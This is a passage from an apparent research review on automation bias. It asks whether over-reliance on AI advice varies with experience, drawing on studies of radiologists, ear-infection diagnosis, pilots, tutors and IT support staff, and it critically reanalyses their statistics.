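It is harder to say whether the novices were more credulous. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images alone. Suppose that, unaided, the novices would have got 36% of them right and the most experienced 82%. Both groups would then have given up about 45% of their right answers, and the whole gap in the table would come from differences in unaided skill. The 36% and 82% are invented, but the published accuracies don't rule them out.

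A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), does include the missing baseline. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Three were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. The AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there in half of the scans.

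The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). At the sites of the false alarms, the residents gave the lowest rating in 63.3% of readings without AI, the middle group in 60.0% and the neuroradiologists in 63.3%. With the false alarm on screen, the residents' rate fell to 23.3%. The middle group's rate fell to 46.7%, a change that was not statistically significant, and the neuroradiologists' rate stayed at 63.3%.

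Because the starting points were so similar, unaided skill at these particular sites cannot explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that inexperienced people are easier to mislead, and it places the middle group between the other two, somewhat nearer to the experts. The false alarms were real mistakes by the software, which had marked loops in blood vessels, small branches and funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins. Neuroradiologists learn to tell these structures from aneurysms, which helps to explain why less experienced people were easier to mislead.

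The change in ratings overstates how often the residents accepted the AI's mistake, since moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" counts as a change even though the reader still thinks there is no aneurysm. But the added suspicion did lead residents to recommend more follow-up MRI scans, for 21 of the 30 false alarms compared with 9 when they read the same scans without AI. The middle group's recommendations rose from 7 to 9, and the experts' fell from 8 to 6.

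The residents also had good reason to follow the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, while the other two groups found at least 94% unaided. A resident who ignored the AI would have avoided some needless scans but missed almost a third of the aneurysms.

Some of the more experienced readers told the researchers that in ordinary practice they might recommend a follow-up for a finding they did not believe, to protect themselves legally. That would make their decisions look more like the residents' than they did in the experiment, even though the experienced readers had recognised the false alarm.

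### Ear infections and the bias index

The largest study with several levels of experience comes from Sweden. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants judged whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They did this once without help, then again in a new order with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. A researcher had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for the other three.

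Hedman and colleagues report an "automation bias" index, taken from work by Cabitza and colleagues on technology dominance. It covers cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI then suggested a wrong one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes the index as an odds ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the AI draws people towards its errors. In the Swedish data, it appears to be the number of right answers that people gave up divided by the number they kept. Participants gave up 174 right answers and kept 148, which gives the published overall value of 1.2.

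An index of this kind converts directly into a yielding rate:

yielding rate = index ÷ (1 + index)

The conversion makes the decline with experience look much less steep. The table's index and accuracies are published figures, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Automation bias index | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
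| Yielding rate | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy on the wrongly advised images, without AI | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy on the same images, with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Added errors (percentage points) | 18 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

Doctors with 11 or more years of experience gave up 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Their accuracy on images with wrong suggestions fell by 20 points, the largest drop of any group. They yielded a little less often than the others but had more right answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, whose index is below 1, but an index below 1 means only that they yielded less than half the time.

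Even the decline in yielding is uncertain. The AI was wrong about only three images, so the most experienced group had roughly 57 right first answers that wrong advice could change, and the students had about 77. The two groups' yielding rates differ by 11 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 9 even if one treats every answer as independent. Some of the yielding was also unrelated to the advice. When the first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, participants still moved to a wrong answer 9% of the time, presumably because they were unsure and answered differently on a second look. The images with wrong advice were harder than the rest (41% right without AI, compared with 67%), so people were probably even less consistent on those.

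The study's results for right advice support the underlying argument better. A second index, the ratio of wrong answers people kept despite right advice to those they corrected, falls from 1.1 among students to 0.68 in the most experienced group. This means that when the AI was right, students corrected about 48% of their mistakes and the most experienced doctors corrected about 60%. The experienced doctors therefore followed right advice more often than the students and wrong advice less often. They were better at telling the two apart, as they should be if checking takes the same skill as diagnosing.

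Another study of ear disease found the opposite pattern, with the middle group deferring most. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested five junior residents, five senior residents and three professors on 100 images, first without AI and three months later with it. When the AI's main diagnosis contradicted their own earlier one, the junior residents accepted the AI's in 79.7% of cases, the senior residents in 84.0% and the professors in 65.8%.

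The AI was right about 95 of the 100 images, so nearly all of its advice deserved to be accepted, and this is not a peak in over-reliance. The senior residents ended up with the highest accuracy, 93.8%, compared with 89.7% for the professors and 86.6% for the juniors. The professors would have done better to accept more of the advice. The gap between junior and senior residents is also small enough to be chance. Still, judging by acceptance rate alone could easily make the middle group look over-reliant when it is the most accurate.

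### Better judgement or less listening

People can avoid following wrong advice by recognising that it is wrong or by ignoring advice in general, but only the first supports the view that skill protects people through better checking. Liu reanalysed data from an experiment on judging art and found that the participants who performed best when advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. If experts have a low rate of over-reliance, we therefore also need to know how they responded to correct advice before crediting better checking.

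A study of radiographers, the staff who take X-ray images, suggests that qualified staff are better than students at judging when to follow AI. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a fracture or other abnormality. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified group's by 4.3. When it was right, both groups gained about the same (13.0 points for students and 14.7 for qualified radiographers). Students also said more often that the diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of the time, against 19.3%).

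The qualified staff seem to have resisted bad advice while still benefiting from good advice. But the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, each person saw only three examinations, and many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. Without AI, the students were right about 50% of the time and the qualified radiographers 57%, on a question with two possible answers, so the study hardly compared novices and experts performing at their usual level.

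A study of tutoring found a different result. For *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Everyone took a short lesson on effective praise, then judged whether tutors' comments to pupils met the lesson's standard. Most of the comments came with a verdict from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 80% of those verdicts to be right.

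On the comments that the AI misjudged, tutors working without it were wrong 52% of the time and non-tutors 54%. When they saw the AI's verdict, their error rates rose to 70% and 80%, averaged over four ways of displaying it. The AI added about 18 points of error among tutors and 26 among non-tutors, so on the face of it, expertise protected the tutors.

But the tutors were no better at the task. Without AI, their overall accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors, so superior skill can hardly explain why they resisted wrong verdicts. They also got more answers wrong when the AI was right (18% against 11%), and their overall accuracy with AI was lower. The tutors followed the AI less, perhaps because they thought of themselves as experts. Other differences may also explain it, since they were 17 years younger on average.

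Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured skill in a small study of quiz players. They ran two tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players between them, each worked with two AI teammates. For each part of a bonus question, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before deciding on a final one. Over-reliance was rare. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right AI answer when their own was wrong 3.9% of the time.

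The weaker teams tended to over-rely on AI and the stronger ones to under-rely, while teams of middling ability balanced the two best. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to correct itself 64.5% of the time, and Gor and colleagues report that highly skilled teams were especially susceptible. Over-reliance fell with skill, as the argument predicts, but this may be partly because strong teams were confident in their own first answers. The study had only nine teams, all of them experienced, so one or two unusual teams could produce the whole pattern.

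The study with the largest contrast also has the least data. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians, about half of them still in training, to decide from medical records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For some records, software marked relevant passages and suggested a conclusion. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of four cases, and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, trainees did slightly better than fully trained clinicians (11 of 16 cases, against 9 of 16).

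Leroy and colleagues attribute this to trainees lacking the experience and self-confidence to challenge the software, and the interaction between training and the software's correctness was statistically significant (p = .031). But the comparison under wrong advice includes only ten decisions, and an exact test on those alone gives a p-value of about .08. The ten decisions also concern only two children, so the choice of cases matters as much as the level of training. One child's record still contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. When participants read that record without the software, three of four trainees made the right decision and neither of the two trained clinicians did.

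### Could these experiments have found a peak?

None of the experiments that measured responses to wrong advice at three or more levels of experience found that the middle group did worst. That counts against a large peak in over-reliance at intermediate skill, but most of the experiments would have missed a modest one. The mammography experiment had 11 radiologists in each of the two lower groups, and individuals varied so much that a gap between those groups would have had to be about 16 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it. The middle group did 5 points better than the least experienced group, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 points better to 6 points worse.

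The aneurysm study was much weaker in this respect. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 208 readings and collected 360, but readings by the same person are not independent. One unusually trusting resident would have affected a third of the novices' readings. A standard two-sided rank test that compares readers instead of readings can never find a significant difference between two groups of three. Even if all three moderately experienced readers had been more biased than all three residents, the p-value would have been .10.

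The Swedish study had far more participants, but only three of its images came with wrong advice. With the two middle bands combined into one group, the study could reliably have detected a difference of about 20 percentage points between that group and the students in how often they yielded to the wrong advice. It would probably have detected a pattern in which 30% of students, 50% of the middle group and 20% of experts yielded, but probably not one in which the middle group yielded only 5 or 10 points more often than the students.

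Years of experience also don't always match skill, which makes the groups harder to compare. In the Swedish study, students diagnosed 64% of the images correctly without AI, while doctors with up to five years of experience diagnosed 61% correctly. The students had recently completed a course on ear, nose and throat medicine, and may have known more about eardrums than doctors who had been working for several years. In the aneurysm study, the middle group was as good as the experts at finding aneurysms. Moderately experienced people can be almost expert at one task and little better than beginners at another, which may be why the middle group resembles the novices in mammography and the experts in neuroradiology.

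Experience may also teach people when to doubt the tool. Kim and colleagues estimate that, if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of the findings flagged by detection software will be real. A radiologist who has worked with similar tools may have learned to expect false alarms, which would protect against over-reliance even if the radiologist were no better at reading the scans.

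In the experiments that measured responses to wrong advice, the proportion of cases where the AI was wrong ranged from 3 of 21 images in the Swedish study to 10 of 20 scans in the aneurysm study. None of them matches the experience of someone who has used a reliable system for months. Frequent errors let skilled people notice that the AI is poor and discount its advice, which could exaggerate their advantage over less skilled people. Building trust in the AI first has the opposite effect. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and the aneurysm readers first saw five examples in which the AI was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies evidence from simulated reading experiments of this kind as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not establish one.

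More basically, hardly any of these participants were beginners of the kind that the case for a peak at intermediate skill requires. The least experienced people in the mammography and aneurysm studies were already doctors specialising in radiology, and the Swedish students were close to qualifying. Someone a few months into neuroradiology could well be the person who knows a little and trusts the AI too much. If so, a steady decline in over-reliance from residents to experts would be the fall after a peak, and the studies would have left out the cautious beginners who come before it. The radiography study included first-year students, but it grouped them with students two and three years ahead.

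The aircraft experiment in nine countries comes closest to filling that gap, since most of its participants were beginners at the task. Participants with higher practice scores switched less often, and the worst performers showed no sign of being more cautious than those who were slightly better. However, switching is only a rough measure of over-reliance.

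## The case that experience gives little protection

Skill helps a person catch wrong advice only if they check it. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms have long argued that people stop checking because they are busy and the system has nearly always been right, and that neither reason has much to do with skill. On this view, long experience gives little protection, because an expert who could easily spot a mistake may never look for it.

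The best-known statement of this view is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency. They traced both problems to how people divide their attention.

### How reliable service lowers attention

Their account runs roughly as follows.

1. A person has several tasks at once, and an automated system takes over one of them.
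2. The system works well, so the person shifts attention to the tasks that still need a human. This is often sensible.
3. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the lapse in checking costs nothing and saves effort. That rewards the person for checking less, and checking declines further.
4. When the system does fail, the person is not looking, or looks without taking in what is there.
5. If the person discovers the failure, trust falls and checking recovers.

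A 2012 review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt also lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias. But the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed that load doesn't always matter.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the last three steps. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and participants could open gauges and graphs to check it before confirming. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half the participants had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

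| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one failure made people much less likely to follow the next wrong diagnosis, although the difference was only seven people and barely significant. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference, and among people who had never seen a failure, fewer went wrong after 20 than after 5. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that failures make people start checking again than to the idea that reliable service steadily makes them check less.

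After an early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but participants who had seen the failure kept checking even after it did. They opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% among participants who had not seen a failure. However, the longest reliable run lasted only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

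Some people followed the wrong diagnosis even after checking it. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 participants who accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the readings contradicted the aid, participants who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each one, but those who missed it did not.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked people what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, and four of those five could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

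These students knew how to check a diagnosis, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their errors well. This is the strongest support for the attentional account. Expertise may still affect attention, though. The same paper cites a 2008 experiment by Schriver and colleagues in which expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present. A reading that doesn't fit may stand out to an expert. And of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 35 still caught its mistake.

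### Pilots and students

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied over-reliance among experts, in this case airline pilots trained on "glass cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors, though more careful people may also just feel more accountable. When explaining their decisions, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which resembles the students' false memory of the nitrogen flow.

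Another cockpit experiment shows more clearly that wrong advice can make professionals perform worse than they would alone. Manzey and colleagues describe how Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. With either version, pilots made more correct decisions when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the aid also recommended actions. This was mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

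Neither experiment included novices, so neither can show how much the pilots' expertise protected them. The nearest comparison is a laboratory study by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that signalled when an event needed a response. The aid failed to signal six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

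The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average (65%), even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Inflated trust doesn't explain this, since students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable and it was actually 94% reliable. Still, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so habitually following the aid helped overall.

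The students and the pilots both missed things and followed bad instructions, but their tasks were different, so this doesn't show that expertise makes no difference. The students played a simplified game for course credit, while the pilots flew much richer scenarios in the kind of cockpit they knew. If the pilots' task was harder, their expertise could have helped them a lot even though their error rates were similar to the students'.

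Experience with a particular system may even make people worse at supervising it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Participants became worse at monitoring as they gained experience with the system, and they also did worse when the system was more reliable or the displays were more demanding. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on two experiments of the same design, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported using automation more often were poorer monitors.

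This fits the attentional account better than the capsule experiment does. In that experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses had no clear effect. The results may differ because the capsule's aid raised an alarm and waited for participants to confirm its diagnosis, which reminded them to check. Participants in the flight simulation had to notice the failure themselves. Approving an AI's recommendations one at a time is more like the capsule task, while watching an AI agent work and stepping in when necessary is more like the flight simulation.

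Bailey and Scerbo varied people's experience with the tool, not their skill at the task. The two often grow together at work, but they may have opposite effects on over-reliance. Suppose skill makes people better at recognising wrong advice, while familiarity with a reliable tool makes them less likely to check its advice. A comparison by years of service could then find no trend, even though skill protects people considerably. An experienced doctor who has just received a new AI system would be less likely to over-rely on it than the same doctor three years later.

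### Prompts that may hurt the best readers

Most of the evidence above concerns whether experts make mistakes at all, but a reanalysis of mammography data suggests that computer advice can harm the performance of the most skilled professionals the most. In the original study, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas and leaves the decision to the reader. On average, the software had no significant effect.

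Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, suspected that opposite effects were cancelling out in the average. They used stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors according to how much they improve the fit, to estimate how the software changed a reader's chance of deciding correctly about a woman with cancer. The estimate depended on how difficult the cancer was to detect and how well the reader could tell cancers from healthy cases. They then used these estimates to group the readers and the cancers.

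| Readers | Cancers | Change in cancers correctly identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | +1.6 percentage points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | −14.5 percentage points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

If every reader judged every cancer both ways, these changes amount to about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980 in the first row and about 13 fewer out of 90 in the second.

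Weaker readers gained because the software had marked most of the easier cancers, which drew their attention to places they had overlooked. The loss among very good readers probably comes from the cancers it left unmarked. These readers sometimes find a cancer that the software misses, but the absence of a mark suggests that there is nothing to find. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a paper on European data protection law, describes an earlier mammography study in which readers took the lack of a prompt on an ambiguous mammogram as reassurance and did not call the patient back. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, stress that a human and a machine working together are often more dependable when they differ. A reader who gives up a finding because the software didn't mark it loses that benefit.

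This need not be complacency. Alberdi (2009) and his co-authors had already argued that errors which look like complacency may come from more complex reasoning under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. A reader who is unsure about a faint, unmarked shadow, and knows that the software usually marks cancers, has some reason to think the shadow harmless. The mistake is to give the missing mark too much weight, which a reader can do while paying full attention.

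If experience gives no protection and the best readers yield to wrong advice as often as anyone else, they should lose the most accuracy, because they have more right answers to give up.

The estimate for the best readers is uncertain. It is based on six people and fifteen cancers, and the confidence interval runs from a small loss to a very large one. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they set the boundaries between the groups using the same data they used to measure the effects, which tends to exaggerate differences. Luck may exaggerate them further, because if some readers ranked among the best partly because they had done unusually well without the software, their results would have dropped on a second reading anyway.

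A later experiment with similar software found no sign that it hurt specialists. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, compared seven specialists in breast imaging with 13 residents on 100 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. With the software, the specialists detected 84% of cancers, up from 81%, and correctly cleared 73% of cancer-free cases, up from 71%. The residents also detected more cancers (78%, up from 75%) but correctly cleared fewer cancer-free cases (70%, down from 73%). None of these changes was statistically significant.

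If anything, the specialists made better use of the marks. But Jung and colleagues grouped people by job rather than measured ability, and they did not look separately at cancers that were hard to see. They also gave every participant a lecture beforehand on the software's typical false marks. Their results can't rule out harm limited to the most difficult cancers, but they make it unlikely that such software generally harms skilled readers. Jung and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which less experienced readers gained the most, including one that found the largest benefit among students.

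### Physicians with training in AI

Skill at a task may not protect people who know little about how AI fails, so physicians trained in using AI should be a harder test of the claim that experience gives little protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references.

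Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations that the researchers had changed to include serious errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the scoring gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and suitable next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

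| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The effect was probably larger still for physicians who read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

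Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice, as in the mammography experiment with planted wrong suggestions. If the physicians would have solved many of these cases unaided, some of the difference must still be over-reliance, but the trial can't show how much.

The trial also didn't include physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it doesn't show that training in AI fails to help. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or they might have lost 5, as Horowitz and Kahn might predict if a 20-hour course gives only a little knowledge.

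The trial was too small to show whether years of practice or earlier use of AI changed the effect. The registered plan was for 25 physicians in each group, enough to detect an overall difference of 8 points, but a comparison of effects between two halves of the sample is much less precise. Judging by the published confidence interval, the harm would have had to differ by about 16 points between more and less experienced physicians for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the whole average effect. The "AI-trained physicians" were also not necessarily experienced diagnosticians, because participants needed only a basic medical degree and registration.

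### Susceptible, but not equally so

Writers easily confuse the claim that experts also make these errors with the claim that experience makes no difference. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* cites the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as showing that radiologists are prone to automation bias "irrespective of experience level". That is true if it means that radiologists at every level were affected, but not if it means that they were affected equally, because the most experienced did much better under wrong advice than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* is more precise in reporting that experience weakened the effect without removing it.

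Researchers can show that wrong advice leads experts into error by giving it to experts and estimating how they would have done without it. To show that over-reliance doesn't vary with skill, they also need to test people at several skill levels and estimate the differences between them precisely enough to rule out any important one. The studies divide as follows.

| Evidence | Do experts err? | Is the curve flat? |
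|---|---|---|
| Pilots with automated aids | Yes | No comparison with novices |
| Qazi and colleagues | Probably, though the physicians' level of skill is unclear | No comparison across experience |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Not a test of task skill | Monitoring worsened with tool experience |
| Povyakalo and colleagues | Yes, on difficult cancers | No, the best readers appear to lose most |
| Mammograms with planted wrong advice | Yes | No, accuracy under wrong advice rose with experience |
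| Brain scans with false alarms | Little sign of it among neuroradiologists | No, residents were affected most |
| Hedman and colleagues | Yes | Uncertain, with yielding falling from 58% to 47% |

None of these studies establishes a flat curve. The Swedish study of ear infections comes closest, but only because its estimate is so imprecise. Its data are compatible with students having a yielding rate anywhere from 6 points lower to 28 points higher than the most experienced doctors. That range is consistent with experience giving no protection or a great deal.

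The attentional account more convincingly explains when skill fails to help. If people don't form their own judgment, their ability to form a good one is of little use. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than laypeople did. But both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds, and explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when the explanations came first.

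Experiments in which people answer alone before seeing any advice may therefore overstate how much experience protects people in ordinary work. In a clinic where the AI's suggestion is on the screen when the doctor opens the file, the most experienced Swedish doctors might have lost some of their small advantage over the students.

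## Whether the middle group gains or loses most from AI advice

The experiments with doctors, pilots and students mostly measured what people lose when automated advice is wrong. People can also lose by ignoring advice that is nearly always right, and moderate experience may then be an advantage. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that people with moderate experience make the best use of AI because experience has two opposite effects. It makes people better at judging advice, though each extra year helps less than the one before, and it also makes them more reluctant to follow algorithms, which is known as algorithm aversion. In their account, beginners can't tell which suggestions are good, and veterans can but reject too many of them.

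The second part of the argument draws on earlier research, including a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore. In their forecasting experiment, laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. National security professionals discounted both, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### An experiment with IT support staff

A large Indian technology company ran the experiment to test a new tool for its IT department. Employees report problems by submitting "tickets", and support staff resolve most of them with one of more than 7,000 sets of instructions, called runbooks. Finding the right runbook can take half an hour. The tool compared the text of a ticket with the runbooks and listed the closest matches. The staff member picked one, checked details such as the server address, and let the tool carry out the steps. Anyone who thought none of the suggestions was right could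 "release" the ticket, which left it unresolved.

After an hour of training, 153 participants had four hours to resolve eight tickets. They usually worked on four by hand and on slightly altered versions of the same four with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right for 90% of tickets, but nobody told the participants this. Overall, they resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how much the tool changed the percentage of tickets resolved in each experience band. The numbers of participants are calculated from the ticket counts, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

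| Years of IT experience | Participants | All tickets | Only tickets seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 45 | −21 points* | −29 points* |
| 4–6 | 44 | +16 points* | −1 point |
| 7–9 | 26 | +20 points* | +21 points* |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5 points | +5 points |

Only the two middle bands did better with the tool. Allen and Choudhury also ran Simonsohn's two-lines test, which supported a peak. The tool's advantage over manual work grew with experience among the less experienced staff and shrank with experience among the more experienced. This test makes their study better evidence of a peak than the nine-country experiment, which relied on a quadratic curve. Allen and Choudhury fitted a quadratic too, and its coefficients put the peak at roughly seven years. A random forest, a machine-learning method that assumes no particular shape, showed the same pattern.

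The gain for people with 4–6 years of experience is less certain. It disappears when only first-time tickets are counted, so having seen the same problem before may have helped them. Allen and Choudhury doubt this because the tool didn't show its steps, so it taught people nothing about solving the ticket by hand. The first-time comparison is also imprecise enough to be consistent with a true gain of 16 points. Still, the only band that gained on both measures had 26 people.

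Senior staff also received different tickets from junior staff, as they do in their normal work. This could distort the comparison if some tickets suited the tool better than others. But the tool was about equally accurate at every level of seniority, and the peak also appeared among mid-level employees alone, who all received tickets from the same pool.

### Why beginners and veterans turned down good advice

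Participants rejected the tool's top suggestion in about 16% of the cases where it was right. (Allen and Choudhury call this an error of commission, though the term usually means following wrong advice.) In most of these cases, they released the ticket instead of choosing another runbook. The least and most experienced staff both did this more than those in between, apparently for different reasons.

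Beginners tended to release difficult tickets. The tickets they released took colleagues at the same level about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. Beginners said in interviews that they released tickets they couldn't evaluate because doing the job by hand seemed easier than repairing the damage if the tool got it wrong. Allen and Choudhury found no sign that the beginner's bubble explained the results, since overconfident beginners would have attempted more tickets and got more of them wrong.

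Veterans released easy and hard tickets alike, which suggests that difficulty wasn't why they released them. They told the interviewers that a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster" gave them too little information to trust the tool, and that they knew how one system could affect another. They also felt responsible for what might follow. "We cannot go blindly before seeing anything and just execute the runbooks," said a participant with 12 years of experience. Mosier and colleagues found that airline pilots who felt accountable checked automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may well both reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

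The veterans could still judge the advice well when they used it. On tickets people attempted with the tool, success rose steadily with experience, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

The scoring makes caution look worse than it would be at work. A released ticket counted as a failure, just as running the wrong runbook did. Normally, someone at the company would resolve a released ticket by hand later, which would take extra time, whereas a wrong runbook could take down an important server. The 21-point loss among beginners partly reflects tickets they might have resolved by hand if the rules had allowed it. The veterans' caution may also have been more reasonable than it looks from the figures, though they were probably too cautious with a tool that was right 90% of the time.

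### When high acceptance is a strength

In both the IT experiment and the nine-country experiment, people in the middle were the most willing to follow the AI. Allen and Choudhury describe this as good use of a tool, while Horowitz and Kahn describe it as automation bias. These descriptions are compatible because the IT tool was right 90% of the time and the aircraft advice only half the time.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose someone answers yes/no questions and would get 68% right alone, which is the share of tickets that the IT staff resolved by hand. Suppose also that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 35.6% of questions:

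- on 0.90 × 0.32 = 28.8% of all questions, the adviser is right and the person wrong;
- on 0.10 × 0.68 = 6.8% of all questions, the person is right and the adviser wrong.

The adviser is therefore right in 81% of the disagreements, and a person who can't tell good advice from bad should always defer to it. If the adviser is right only 50% of the time overall, it is right in 32% of the disagreements, and the same person should never defer. Deferring makes no difference to average accuracy when the adviser is as accurate as the person. A group that accepts more advice than others will look wise with a good adviser and gullible with a bad one, even if it behaves the same way with both.

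By this standard, the IT staff as a whole accepted too few of the tool's suggestions. They chose the right runbook for 80% of tickets, and would have reached 90% by always taking the top suggestion. But these averages don't show what the middle group would have done with a worse tool. The top suggestion was wrong on only about 60 tickets, and participants found the right runbook on 22 of them. Allen and Choudhury count the other 38 as acceptances of wrong advice. Some of these were probably releases, because the published percentages don't account for people who rejected a wrong suggestion without finding the right runbook. About 60 tickets spread over four bands are too few to show who over-relied most.

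### Blood vessels and an AI that was often wrong

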